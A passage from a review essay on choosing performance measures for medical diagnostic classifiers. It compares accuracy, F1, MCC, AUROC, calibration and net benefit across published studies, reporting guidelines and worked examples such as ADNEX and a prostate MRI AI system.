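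The experiment provides little evidence about rare diseases. The smaller class made up less than 20% of cases in only one of the 15 two-class data sets, where it made up 6%. The 18 measures also leave out MCC, the AUPRC and net benefit, and averaging F1 over the classes removes the asymmetry that distinguishes it from the other measures. Disagreements are probably more common in screening studies than these correlations suggest.

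In *On the Suitability of Numerical Performance Measures for Class Imbalance Problems*, García, Sánchez and Mollineda compared 13 measures on simulated classifiers, using data with 5% to 25% positive cases. Accuracy correlated negatively with sensitivity, which they take as proof that accuracy is unsuitable for imbalanced data. But they distorted the scores of positive and negative cases by amounts that added up to a fixed total, so sensitivity tended to rise as specificity fell. At a prevalence of 5%, accuracy rises only if sensitivity gains more than 19 points for every point of specificity lost.

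They recommend measures that correlate positively with sensitivity, including balanced accuracy and an index that García and others proposed in 2010. A positive correlation with sensitivity isn't enough to show that a measure is good, because a classifier that labels everyone positive has the highest possible sensitivity.

### Which measure finds the better model?

Correlations show whether two measures agree, but not which one is right when they don't. Ferri and colleagues therefore created pairs of artificial models with a known better model in each. They gave 100 cases random probabilities and labelled those above 0.5 as positive. To make the first model, they replaced ten of the probabilities at random, and to make the second, they replaced another ten. The first was therefore about 95% accurate and the second about 90%. They then added four kinds of noise and counted how often the second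 model scored better on each measure, using 10,000 pairs at each noise level.

| What the noise changed | Fewest wrong choices | Most wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | Verdict-based measures (0.29) | Log loss (0.33) |
| Predicted probabilities | AUROC and Brier score (0.09) | Verdict-based measures (0.18), or log loss under heavy noise |
| Order of the cases | AUROC and most probability measures | Verdict-based measures |
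| Number of positive cases | Accuracy | AUROC and its hybrids |

The second row shows the largest measured gap. Small errors in the probabilities move cases near the threshold to the other side, which changes accuracy, but they barely affect the order of the other cases. This may help explain why Rosset found in 2004 that choosing models by their AUROC in one sample led to higher accuracy in new data than choosing them by accuracy, a result Ferri and colleagues call surprising. The gap between 0.29 and 0.33 in the first row is too small to justify choosing one measure over the other.

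Accuracy did well in the last test because of how the researchers built the models. Even with about one positive case left, it gave the wrong answer in only 3.4% of comparisons. The second model was worse in both classes, so their errors on the 50 negative cases were still enough for accuracy to separate them. If the models had differed only in how many rare cases they found, their accuracy would hardly have differed. The AUROC did badly because, with one positive case, it depends entirely on that case's rank.

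### Measures that cannot disagree

Algebra alone can show that some pairs of measures always rank classifiers in the same order. In *Evaluation of Performance Measures for Classifiers Comparison*, Labatut and Cherifi (2011) treat two measures as equivalent if one always rises with the other, even if their values differ, provided the researcher only wants to know which classifier is best on one data set. The Jaccard coefficient, TP / (TP + FP + FN), equals F1 / (2 − F1), so it always ranks classifiers in the same order as F1, and reporting both adds no evidence about which classifier is better.

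For the other measures, Labatut and Cherifi used two series of three-class confusion matrices. In one series, all the classes had the same error rate, and in the other, only the first class had errors. For each measure, they plotted which matrices from the two series received the same value. When the classes were equal in size, accuracy, kappa and two other chance-corrected measures gave identical plots. When the sizes differed, only kappa's plot differed from accuracy's, because kappa's correction for chance depends on the classifier's predictions. The other two corrections, as Labatut and Cherifi define them, depend only on the true class sizes, which are the same for every classifier.

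They also give an example in which the measures rank two classifiers differently. The first has an accuracy of 0.79 and a kappa of 0.69, and the second has 0.78 and 0.67. But the second has a higher classification success index (0.62 against 0.60), which is the average of sensitivity + PPV − 1 over the classes. Such a reversal would usually be noise. If two classifiers classified 10% of patients differently, a study would need about 7,800 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy of one percentage point.

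Labatut and Cherifi recommend plain accuracy for overall performance, and sensitivity and PPV for a single class. Their criteria made this outcome likely. They compare classifiers only on the same data, so the objection that accuracy changes with prevalence does not apply, and they place a high value on ease of interpretation. They leave the unequal harm of errors to a separate table of weights, although in diagnosis which classifier is better often depends on those weights.

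### How the benchmarks chose their winners

Luque, Carrasco and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of class imbalance in classification performance metrics*, used simulation to isolate the effect of class imbalance. They rescaled all the measures to run from 0 to 1 and defined a measure's bias as its value at a given prevalence minus its value at 50% prevalence, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged. They gave equal weight to every value of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence from 0 to 1. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) bias.

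| Measure | All prevalences | Prevalence close to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, specificity, their geometric mean, Youden's index | 0 | 0 |
| MCC | 0.055 | 0.213 |
| PPV + NPV − 1 | 0.086 | 0.226 |
| Accuracy | 0.118 | 0.204 |
| F1 | 0.174 | 0.534 |
| PPV, NPV | 0.271 | 0.554 |

The zeros follow from the definition, because those measures use only sensitivity and specificity. Luque and colleagues recommend the geometric mean or Youden's index, but prefer MCC if errors must count as well as successes. But sensitivity and specificity already count errors, since a sensitivity of 0.90 means that the classifier misses 10% of cases. MCC instead adds information about the predictive values. Its low average bias depends on giving every prevalence equal weight. When the disease is very rare, MCC is slightly more biased than accuracy.

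In *BenchMetrics*, Canbek, Taskaya Temizel and Sagiroglu ranked 13 measures, with MCC first, followed by balanced accuracy and Youden's index. They calculated each measure for every possible confusion matrix with a given number of cases, from 286 matrices for ten cases to 2.67 million for 250, and used no real classifiers. They scored the measures on eight mathematical criteria and seven "meta-metrics", two of which extend Huang and Ling's consistency and discriminancy.

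Balanced accuracy and Youden's index always rank classifiers identically, so their different places in the ranking of measures can't reflect a difference in which classifiers they lead people to choose. Measures also lose credit under the first criterion if they use the numbers of diseased and healthy patients but not the numbers of positive and negative results. This lowers the scores of balanced accuracy and Youden's index, even though it is why they don't change with prevalence. In the mathematical stage, MCC and kappa tied for first and F1 came third, ahead of balanced accuracy and Youden's index.

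One meta-metric is meant to detect sensitivity to imbalance by checking whether a measure's values correlate with prevalence across all the confusion matrices, but it gives accuracy and MCC a perfect score. Each matrix has a counterpart in which the classifier's positive and negative predictions are swapped. The swap leaves prevalence unchanged but reverses the sign of MCC and turns an accuracy of 0.9 into 0.1. The effects of prevalence on good and bad classifiers therefore cancel out, and the correlation is zero.

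Another meta-metric is whether a measure ever gets worse when the classifier makes fewer errors. Kappa scores lower on this one because it falls from −0.176 to −0.189 when one of seven false positives is removed from a table with one true positive, one false negative and one true negative. But this can happen only if the classifier is worse than chance. Half the space of matrices represents classifiers at or below chance, whereas fewer than 1% of the 250-case matrices have a prevalence below 5%. MCC ranked first on a set of criteria that gives little weight to rare diseases and none to the relative harm of false positives and false negatives.

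### Four measures, four orders

Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, compared five classifiers that label music clips with one or more of six emotions. They used F1, the Brier score, the AUROC and nDCG, which gives more credit the higher a classifier ranks a clip's correct emotions. The five classifiers came out in a different order on each measure.

This is less striking than it sounds, because five classifiers can be ordered in 120 ways, and four random rankings would all differ from one another 95% of the time. The experiment also used a single split of the data, with 178 clips in the test set. A calibrated neural network ranked first on three measures but scored lower on nDCG than its uncalibrated version, 0.7339 to 0.7343. For comparison, the AUROC for one of the emotions, present in 50 of the clips, has a standard error of about 0.04 by the Hanley-McNeil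 formula.

Some of the shifts were larger. The random forest was second by Brier score but fourth by AUROC and last by nDCG, though a different rule for ties would have moved it out of last place. Boosted trees were last by Brier score and third by AUROC. But all five Brier scores were between 0.131 and 0.142, so even these shifts could be due to chance. Prati and Johari warn against drawing conclusions from individual positions.

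A second test in the same paper gives better evidence of a real disagreement. It raised all of one model's probabilities to the same power, which preserves their order, so the AUROC and nDCG didn't change. The Brier score was best close to the original probabilities. The mean absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule, was best at a power of 2.16, where it fell from 0.290 to 0.262. At that power, a prediction of 50% becomes 22%. A developer who minimised this error would choose the distorted model, and a larger test set would be unlikely to change that.

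Other disagreements are also predictable. Ferri and colleagues cite studies in which pruning a decision tree, which merges some of its branches, usually raised accuracy but lowered the AUROC. Merging branches gives more patients the same score, so the tree can no longer rank them against each other. Ferri and colleagues also cite two comparisons of naive Bayes with pruned trees, in which accuracy was very similar but naive Bayes had a significantly higher AUROC.

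A reversal is convincing if the interval for the difference between the two classifiers lies entirely above zero on one measure and entirely below it on the other. If the classifiers tie on one measure and differ clearly on the other, the results don't contradict each other, and the second measure can be used to choose between the classifiers if it suits the purpose.

Disagreements between measures in medical data can be far too large to be due to chance. Recalibrating ADNEX improved its Brier score but lowered its accuracy, because it corrected 13 classifications and made 105 correct ones wrong. If each change had been equally likely to help or hurt, this result would be more than eight standard errors from an even split. Testing more women would make the fall in accuracy more certain, but it would not show whether the extra cancers found are worth the extra false alarms.

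## Can any measure have every desirable property?

Comparisons on real data show how often two measures disagree, but not which one to trust. Some researchers therefore list the properties a good measure should have, then prove which measures have them. If one measure had them all, that would settle most of the debate over which to use.

### What each measure ignores

In *A systematic analysis of performance measures for classification tasks* (2009), Sokolova and Lapalme examined which changes to a confusion matrix leave the value of each of 24 measures the same. One kind of change alters only one cell. Another swaps TP with TN and FN with FP, as happens when health becomes the positive class instead of disease.

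A classifier tested on 100 patients gives 40 true positives, 10 false negatives, 20 false positives and 30 true negatives. The table shows the effect of adding 100 true negatives and of swapping the classes in the original data.

| Measure | Original | 100 more true negatives | Classes swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| PPV | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
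| F1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| MCC | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

The extra true negatives raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.85 but leave F1 at 0.73. García and colleagues applied five of Sokolova and Lapalme's changes to 13 measures. Sensitivity uses only diseased patients, specificity only healthy ones, and PPV only those who test positive. F1 uses every cell except the true negatives. Accuracy, balanced accuracy and kappa use all four cells, but they stay the same when the diseased and healthy classes are swapped.

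García and colleagues think that a robust measure should detect every change, so they criticize accuracy and kappa for staying the same after the swap. This standard is doubtful, because a measure that rises with every added true negative also rises when a study recruits people who are obviously healthy. Whether a measure should ignore a change depends on whether the change matters to the user, and the matrix doesn't contain that information.

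### Nine requirements

In *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (2022), Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues define nine properties they consider desirable in many applications and prove which measures have them. The table gives their results for two-class problems.

| Property | Requirement | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Kappa | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal agreement | Only perfect predictions get the top score | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
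| Minimal agreement | Predictions get the bottom score if, and only if, all are wrong | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Class symmetry | Swapping disease and health changes nothing | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Symmetry | Swapping predicted and true labels changes nothing | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Distance | The shortfall from the top score behaves like a distance | yes | no | no | no | no |
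| Monotonicity | Correcting an error raises the score | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Strong monotonicity | Adding a correct prediction or removing a wrong one raises the score | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Constant baseline | Random guesses average the same score, however many patients they call positive | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Approximate constant baseline | The same, but only for a guess whose counts equal their expected values | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

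Two of the entries have exceptions when there are no true positives. In that case, correcting a false positive leaves F1 at zero, and removing a false negative leaves balanced accuracy unchanged.

Kappa lacks the minimal agreement property because its lowest value depends on prevalence. A classifier that is wrong about every patient has a kappa of −1 if half of them have the disease, but −0.22 if a tenth do.

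Accuracy lacks only the two baseline properties, but these matter most when a disease is rare. Suppose 10% of patients have the disease and someone guesses at random. Calling 10% of patients positive gives an average accuracy of 0.82, while calling 90% positive gives 0.18. F1 rises from 0.10 to 0.18. The guesses are equally uninformative in both cases, and balanced accuracy stays at 0.5 and MCC at zero.

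Balanced accuracy's lack of symmetry is much less worrying. Swapping the predicted and true labels turns sensitivity and specificity into PPV and NPV, and a doctor has no reason to want the same answer from both pairs. Gösgens and colleagues accept that some applications need an asymmetric measure. They also disagree with García and colleagues about whether F1's response to swapping the classes is a strength or a defect.

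The nine properties don't include independence from prevalence, which would help anyone comparing studies. Adding it would create a conflict. A measure that is independent of prevalence stays the same when both cells for healthy patients are multiplied by ten. If it is also symmetric, it must stay the same when both cells for positive results are multiplied by ten. The diagnostic odds ratio, and measures calculated from it alone, meet both conditions. But the odds ratio is infinite when there are no false positives or no false negatives, so a test with no false negatives and a thousand false positives gets the same value as a perfect one.

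### Why a distance can't have a constant baseline

No measure in the table has all nine properties, and Gösgens and colleagues prove that none can, because monotonicity, distance and a constant baseline cannot all hold at once.

A distance has to obey the triangle inequality, which means that going from one set of labels to another is never longer than going by way of a third. It must also be the same in both directions. Ten patients, one of them diseased, are enough to show the conflict. Consider three wrong answers and their distances from the truth:

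- *X*, for calling one patient positive, and the wrong one
- *Y*, for calling two patients positive, one of them correctly
- *Z*, for calling two patients positive, both wrongly

Someone who picks one patient at random is right one time in ten, so the average distance is 9*X*/10. Someone who picks two at random includes the diseased patient two times in ten, so the average is (2*Y* + 8*Z*)/10. A constant baseline makes these averages equal:

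9*X* = 2*Y* + 8*Z*

In three sets of labels, the positives are only the first patient, only the second, or both. The first two sets are *X* apart, and each is *Y* from the third, so the triangle inequality requires *X* ≤ 2*Y*. Substituting this into the equation gives 9*X* ≥ *X* + 8*Z*, so *X* ≥ *Z*. But *Z* is the distance for an answer with the same mistakes as *X* plus one more false positive, so monotonicity requires *Z* to be larger than *X*.

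Accuracy and MCC each break a different part of the argument:

| | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| *X* | 0.20 | 1.11 |
| *Y* | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| *Z* | 0.30 | 1.17 |
| Constant baseline: 9*X* = 2*Y* + 8*Z* | 1.8 and 2.6, broken | 10 and 10, kept |
| Triangle inequality: *X* ≤ 2*Y* | 0.20 and 0.20, kept | 1.11 and 0.67, broken |

Gösgens and colleagues want a distance partly because the reference standard may itself be wrong. If predictions are close to the reference standard, and the reference standard is close to the truth, the predictions should be fairly close to the truth. Accuracy guarantees this. If histology had misclassified 22 of the 894 women in the ADNEX data (2.5%), the model's true accuracy would still be within 0.025 of the measured 0.794.

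MCC can provide a similar guarantee if it is converted into an angle. The correlation distance, arccos(MCC)/π, is a true distance and keeps the baseline approximately constant. But the guarantee is weak. If histology had 22 errors, its MCC with the truth would be about 0.95, and the triangle inequality would only limit ADNEX's true MCC to between 0.35 and 0.84. Relabelling any 22 women in the actual table keeps it between about 0.56 and 0.69. A diagnostic study therefore loses very little by using a measure that isn't a distance.

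Without the distance property, many measures have all the remaining properties. Gösgens and colleagues describe a family of such measures that divide TP × TN − FP × FN by different kinds of average. The family includes MCC and symmetric balanced accuracy, which is the mean of sensitivity, specificity, PPV and NPV and equals 0.81 for ADNEX.

MCC and symmetric balanced accuracy can differ considerably. MCC is the geometric mean of Youden's index and PPV + NPV − 1, while symmetric balanced accuracy, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, is their arithmetic mean. For the test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 at a prevalence of 1%, MCC is 0.26 and the rescaled symmetric balanced accuracy is 0.44. The list of properties gives no reason to prefer either, and Gösgens and colleagues leave open whether a better list could single out one measure.

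*Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* recommends the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for two classes but symmetric balanced accuracy for more, because MCC is no longer monotone with three classes, meaning that it can rise when a correct prediction is changed to a wrong one. In one example with nine cases, such a change raises MCC from 0.400 to 0.411.

### Do measures with better properties agree more?

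Gösgens and colleagues also tested how often the measures rank classifiers differently, starting with every possible pair of predictions for data sets of two to ten cases. With two cases, all eight measures they compared always agreed. The last pair to disagree was MCC and symmetric balanced accuracy, which did so only with nine or more cases. Gösgens and colleagues take this as a sign that good measures tend to agree. But these two have the same numerator, so they would tend to agree whether or not they were good.

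The second experiment used a rain forecasting model at the Russian company Yandex. The model gave a probability of rain for 12 periods, from ten minutes to two hours ahead, and the researchers converted it into yes-or-no forecasts at six thresholds. For each period on each of 12 days, they checked whether two measures ranked the thresholds in the same order. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the rankings differed.

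| | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Kappa | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.5 | 41.0 | 37.5 | 44.3 |
| Balanced accuracy | | 55.6 | 58.9 | 52.0 |
| F1 | | | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Kappa | | | | 6.7 |

In Yandex's experiment, accuracy and balanced accuracy disagreed almost every time, although their rank correlation was 0.92 in the experiment by Ferri and colleagues. The results differ because Yandex's six "classifiers" were one model at six thresholds. Accuracy favoured high thresholds, which avoid false alarms, while balanced accuracy favoured low ones, which catch more rain. Yandex's experiment is therefore good evidence that the choice of measure can determine the choice of threshold, but it provides little evidence of how often measures disagree about which model is better.

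In these results, measures with more of the nine properties also didn't consistently agree more. F1 lacks six of them but disagreed with MCC in only 3.4% of comparisons, while balanced accuracy lacks two and disagreed with MCC in 52%. Even symmetric balanced accuracy, which is from the same family as MCC, disagreed with it in 11.4%.

In a third test, seven programs sorted texts by sentiment into five classes of unequal size. The same program ranked first on every measure, but another, FastText, ranked second by balanced accuracy, F1 and kappa, fourth by MCC and fifth by accuracy. The published table gives only ranks, so these programs may have been nearly tied. In a fourth test, on the balanced ImageNet collection of photographs, two models that swapped places on some measures were nearly tied, with accuracies of 86.46% and 86.43%.

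### Sorting 32 measures with two tests

Van Calster and colleagues use a much shorter list of requirements. A measure should be proper, meaning that wrong probabilities can't have a better expected score than the correct ones. It should also have a clear purpose, either describing statistical performance or assessing decisions in a way that correctly accounts for the harms of each type of error. They also consider ease of interpretation desirable, but don't score measures on it because it depends on the reader.

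| Type of measure | Number | Pass both | Improper only | Unclear purpose only | Fail both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Calibration | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall performance | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Classification at one threshold | 11 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Clinical utility | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 17 | 12 | 2 | 1 |

The AUROC passes both tests. The AUPRC and the partial AUROC have an unclear purpose because they account for the harm of errors only indirectly. The two improper measures of overall performance are the mean absolute error and the discrimination slope, which is the average predicted risk of diseased patients minus that of healthy ones. Only F1 fails both tests. The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, reports the same totals.

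The totals depend partly on how the measures are counted. Log loss and the log-likelihood count as separate measures, although they differ only in sign, and net benefit appears in both raw and standardised form. The criterion for properness is also fairly lenient. It accepts semi-proper measures, including the AUROC and net benefit, which would otherwise not be among the 17.

The second test involves more judgement than the first. F1 fails it because it ignores true negatives, which Van Calster and colleagues regard as mixing classification with utility. But sensitivity and PPV, whose harmonic mean is F1, also ignore true negatives, and both pass. People use F1 as an overall verdict on a diagnostic test, while sensitivity and PPV each describe one aspect of it, but that is an objection to how people use F1. The case against F1 is stronger on the first test, and in the examples where Assel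 and Vickers found that it favoured the wrong diagnostic test for cancer. The general F score can weight recall and precision differently, but they note that nearly everyone weights the two equally.

An improper measure doesn't always mislead. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, the mean absolute error improved from 0.243 to 0.237 and the discrimination slope from 0.509 to 0.525, and the proper measures improved too. But an improper measure can give wrong probabilities a better score than correct ones, so an improvement in it is weak evidence that the probabilities got better.

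### Why MCC does well on one list and badly on the other

MCC has eight of the nine properties on Gösgens and colleagues' list, but Van Calster and colleagues advise against it. These positions are mathematically consistent because they concern different steps. Gösgens and colleagues start with labels and ask whether a measure compares them sensibly with the truth, leaving out measures of probabilities and rankings. Properness concerns the earlier step, in which a model produces probabilities and a threshold chosen on medical grounds turns them into labels. When ADNEX was recalibrated, MCC fell because the new labels were less closely correlated with the diagnoses. The fall correctly reflected the change in the labels, but the 10% threshold already implied that extra false alarms were acceptable.

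Net benefit passes both of Van Calster and colleagues' tests, but judged against Gösgens and colleagues' list, it meets little beyond the requirement that correcting a wrong prediction should raise the score. Its maximum is the prevalence, which varies between studies. It changes if the diseased and healthy classes are swapped, and it has no constant baseline, because the net benefit of treating people at random depends on how many are treated.

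These are defects only if the aim is to measure agreement between two sets of labels. Treating people at random does net good if the prevalence is above the treatment threshold and net harm if it is below, and a measure of clinical value ought to reflect this. Van Calster and colleagues' tests are therefore more relevant to a doctor choosing whom to treat. Gösgens and colleagues' list is more useful when only the labels are available and neither kind of error is known to be worse.

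### Starting from the user's preferences

Piérard, Halin and colleagues (2024) build the user's preferences into the theory in *Foundations of the Theory of Performance-Based Ranking*, partly in response to careless practice in competitions. They cite a review of 150 biomedical image analysis contests, in which the organisers justified their choice of scores only 23% of the time.

Their theory treats a classifier's performance as the probabilities of the possible outcomes, which here are the four cells of the confusion matrix as shares of all patients. Each outcome has a satisfaction, usually 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and an importance, which the user chooses. A ranking score is the share of the total importance that comes from correct predictions. With *w* for the importance of each outcome,

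ranking score = (*w*_TP × TP + *w*_TN × TN) / (*w*_TP × TP + *w*_TN × TN + *w*_FP × FP + *w*_FN × FN)

If all four weights are equal, the score is accuracy. If only diseased patients count, it is sensitivity, and if only positive results count, it is PPV. Weights of 2 for true positives, 1 for each kind of error and 0 for true negatives give F1. Piérard and colleagues prove that rankings based on these scores satisfy three axioms that they think any ranking should obey, and that rankings based on some other popular scores don't always satisfy them.

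Satisfying the axioms doesn't make a score suitable for a particular clinic, since F1 satisfies them whatever the harms are. But the weights can express those harms. If outcomes for women with cancer count nine times as much as outcomes for women without it, ADNEX's score rises slightly after recalibration, from 0.921 to 0.924, as does its net benefit.

Piérard and colleagues warn that a score's formula can mislead readers about the priorities it reflects, because different weights can produce the same ranking when prevalence is fixed. They also point out that people reading ROC and precision-recall graphs draw different conclusions from the same results. Suppose one classifier finds 50 of 100 cases and raises 10 false alarms among 100 healthy people, while another finds 90 cases and raises 15 false alarms. The second has higher precision and higher recall, so it looks better on a precision-recall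 graph. On a ROC graph it has higher sensitivity but lower specificity, so the choice depends on whether finding 40 more cases justifies five more false alarms.

Hand and colleagues argue that the problem should determine which measure is used. They separate a measure's structural properties from those that relate to the purpose of the research, and complain that most reviews don't clearly distinguish the two. Symmetry, for example, is structural, while the relative harm of a missed case depends on the problem.

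A single number will always leave something out, because it takes two numbers to describe a classifier's results on a given test set. The numbers of diseased and healthy patients are fixed, so two values, such as sensitivity and specificity, determine the whole confusion matrix. Choosing a summary measure means choosing which combinations of the two count as equally good. In a simulation by Hand and colleagues, the best straight line for separating two groups of points lay at a very different angle depending on whether they optimised MCC, the error rate or the F-measure.

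Using several measures together doesn't avoid having to decide how much each one matters. Suppose one measure ranks three classifiers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B on two measures, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so none of them wins overall. A weighted sum of the three measures would produce a winner, but Hand and colleagues point out that such a sum is another measure, and someone still has to choose the weights.

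## What should a diagnostic study report, and what do studies report?

If a hospital's priorities or prevalence differ from those in a study, it needs results it can recalculate for its own setting, and a single summary measure doesn't allow that. In guidance written for STRATOS, an international initiative on statistical methods, Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting four results in nearly every validation study. The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, keeps the same four.

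| Result | What it shows | ADNEX |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | How well the scores separate diseased from healthy patients | 0.91 |
| Smoothed calibration plot | Which predicted risks are too high or too low | Too low almost everywhere |
| Net benefit with a decision curve | Whether using the model beats treating everyone or no one | 0.443 at a threshold of 10%, against 0.428 for operating on everyone |
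| Predicted risks of diseased and healthy patients, plotted separately | How many patients get a clear answer | Mostly very low for benign tumours, moderate to high for malignant ones |

A low AUROC suggests that the model needs better predictors. Poor calibration often means that the new hospital differs from the ones where researchers built the model. Net benefit helps a doctor or patient decide whether to use the model.

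Van Calster and colleagues treat sensitivity and specificity, or PPV and NPV, as optional additions. They also think the ROC curve adds little to the area under it. This advice suits a hospital whose prevalence is close to the study's. A hospital with a different prevalence needs the sensitivity and specificity at its chosen threshold to recalculate net benefit, so a table of both across the plausible thresholds is more useful than "optional" suggests.

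Van Calster and colleagues ask for confidence intervals on everything except measures of clinical utility, where statisticians still disagree about them. If a model is tested only on the population it was built from, they accept the O:E ratio and calibration slope in place of a full calibration plot.

### What the guidelines ask for

Several other documents cover reporting, each with a different scope. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) covers studies of how accurately an AI system detects a disease. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, STARD-AI extends the older STARD checklist to data origin, labelling, algorithm development, testing on outside data and fairness.

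The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers prediction models, whether built with regression or machine learning. It has 27 items and replaces a checklist from 2015. A study of a system like ADNEX, which gives a probability that doctors compare with a threshold, could reasonably follow both guidelines.

STARD-AI and TRIPOD+AI list what authors should report, but a badly designed study can still report all of it. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides a tool for judging the design. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it. Five of the questions about testing, paraphrased below, are directly relevant to performance measures.

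| Question | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Do the patients represent the intended population? | Too many diseased patients in the test set |
| Did everyone's outcome get the same kind of assessment? | Reference standard only for patients who tested positive |
| Did the assessors work without the predictor data? | Reference standard that reuses the scan under test |
| If developers corrected for class imbalance, did they test on uncorrected data? | Artificial prevalence |
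| Did the researchers evaluate performance appropriately, for example with calibration, discrimination and net benefit? | An AUROC and nothing else |

The last question lists three of the four STRATOS results, but this isn't independent support for them. Six people, including Van Calster, Collins and Moons, are authors of the STRATOS guidance, TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI. The PROBAST+AI questions come from expert surveys and a consensus meeting, not from evidence that studies that satisfy them lead to better care.

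Metrics Reloaded, a 2024 set of recommendations for image analysis, provides decision trees for choosing performance measures. It is useful for tasks such as marking lesions on a scan, which the STRATOS guidance does not cover.

ROADMAP, the Radiology Ontology of AI Datasets, Models and Projects, gained a taxonomy of 207 metrics in 2026. Each entry has a definition that both people and software can read, and many list formulas, limits and alternative names. The entry for the true positive rate, for example, lists sensitivity and recall as synonyms. Software could use the taxonomy to check whether a paper reports any measure of calibration. The taxonomy doesn't include guidance on which metrics to choose, and a paper could report dozens of them without including net benefit.

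### What studies report

Machine learning papers mostly report other measures. Flores and colleagues used a language model to identify the measures in 2,610 papers from the 2024 ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health) conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure for binary classifiers at ICML and FAccT, where more than half of the papers used it. At CHIL, the AUROC was most common, and the AUPRC was also common. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score, and fewer than 5% used log loss.

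Most of the ICML papers are not about diagnosis. The language model may also have misread some papers, and the published error bars account only for sampling variation. But the gap between accuracy and the proper measures is too large for a moderate rate of misreading to explain.

The evidence for medical journals is less exact. Van Calster and colleagues cite four papers to support their claim that studies report discrimination more often than calibration. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate medical AI, finds that diagnostic papers frequently omit how the researchers chose the threshold, how they handled missing data and how uncertain the results are. Neither source gives percentages, so it is unclear exactly how common these problems are.

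The word "accuracy" causes further confusion in studies of chatbots. Researchers typically give a chatbot a set of case descriptions and report the share it diagnoses correctly as its accuracy. This share is neither sensitivity nor specificity, which are each defined for one particular disease.

Suppose two chatbots each diagnose 70 of 100 cases correctly, giving both a "diagnostic accuracy" of 70%. Ten of the patients have a blood clot in the lung. One chatbot recognises all ten clots but also diagnoses a clot in 15 of the other 90 patients, so its sensitivity for clots is 100% and its specificity is 83%. The other misses all ten, so its sensitivity is zero. The accuracy figure doesn't show this difference. If every case describes a sick patient, it also doesn't show how often a chatbot would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

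### One AI system at three prevalences

A study of prostate MRI shows how much a hospital can learn from the published numbers. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) describes tests of PI-CAI-2B, an AI system for detecting clinically significant cancer, on three groups of men from outside its training data. The study's protocol, *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025), gives the prevalence in each group.

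Hall also reports a high-specificity threshold with a sensitivity of 73% to 76% and a specificity of 88% to 90%. The last three columns are calculated by assuming a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 89% in every group.

| Group | Men | Prevalence | AUROC | PPV | NPV | Needless biopsies avoided per cancer missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME (suspected cancer) | 476 | 30% | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 8 |
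| STHLM3-MRI (screening) | 1,108 | 17% | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 17 |
| IP1-PROSTAGRAM (screening) | 390 | 4% | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 85 |

The AUROCs are similar, but three in four men with a positive result have cancer in the first group, compared with fewer than one in four in the last. A hospital with a prevalence of 10% can estimate its own figure from the positive likelihood ratio, which is 0.75 / 0.11, or 6.8. Multiplying the pre-test odds of 1 to 9 by this ratio gives a 43% probability of cancer after a positive result.

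The best decision also depends on the group. If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, then for the two screening groups, using the AI at this threshold is better than performing a biopsy on everyone. For PRIME it is slightly worse, because the AI avoids only eight needless biopsies for each cancer it misses. A lower threshold would probably suit PRIME better.

These estimates are rough because Hall's sensitivity and specificity come from a subset of men with histology, who may not resemble the rest. The AUROC of 0.84 for IP1-PROSTAGRAM is also imprecise. A prevalence of 4% means about 16 cancers, for which the Hanley-McNeil formula gives an interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.96.

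Some studies omit results that a hospital needs. PI-CAI-2B gives each man a likelihood score from 0 to 100, but its protocol includes no plan for a calibration plot or a decision curve. Without a calibration plot, a doctor can't tell whether a score of 20 means a 20% risk. Hall reports that in STHLM3-MRI the AI found over 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. Readers can't weigh the extra cancers against the extra biopsies without the counts. If the radiologists had found 100 cancers with 50 unnecessary biopsies, doubling those biopsies would add about two for each extra cancer found, but if they had started with 200, it would add nearly eight.

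### Agreement with the usual diagnosis

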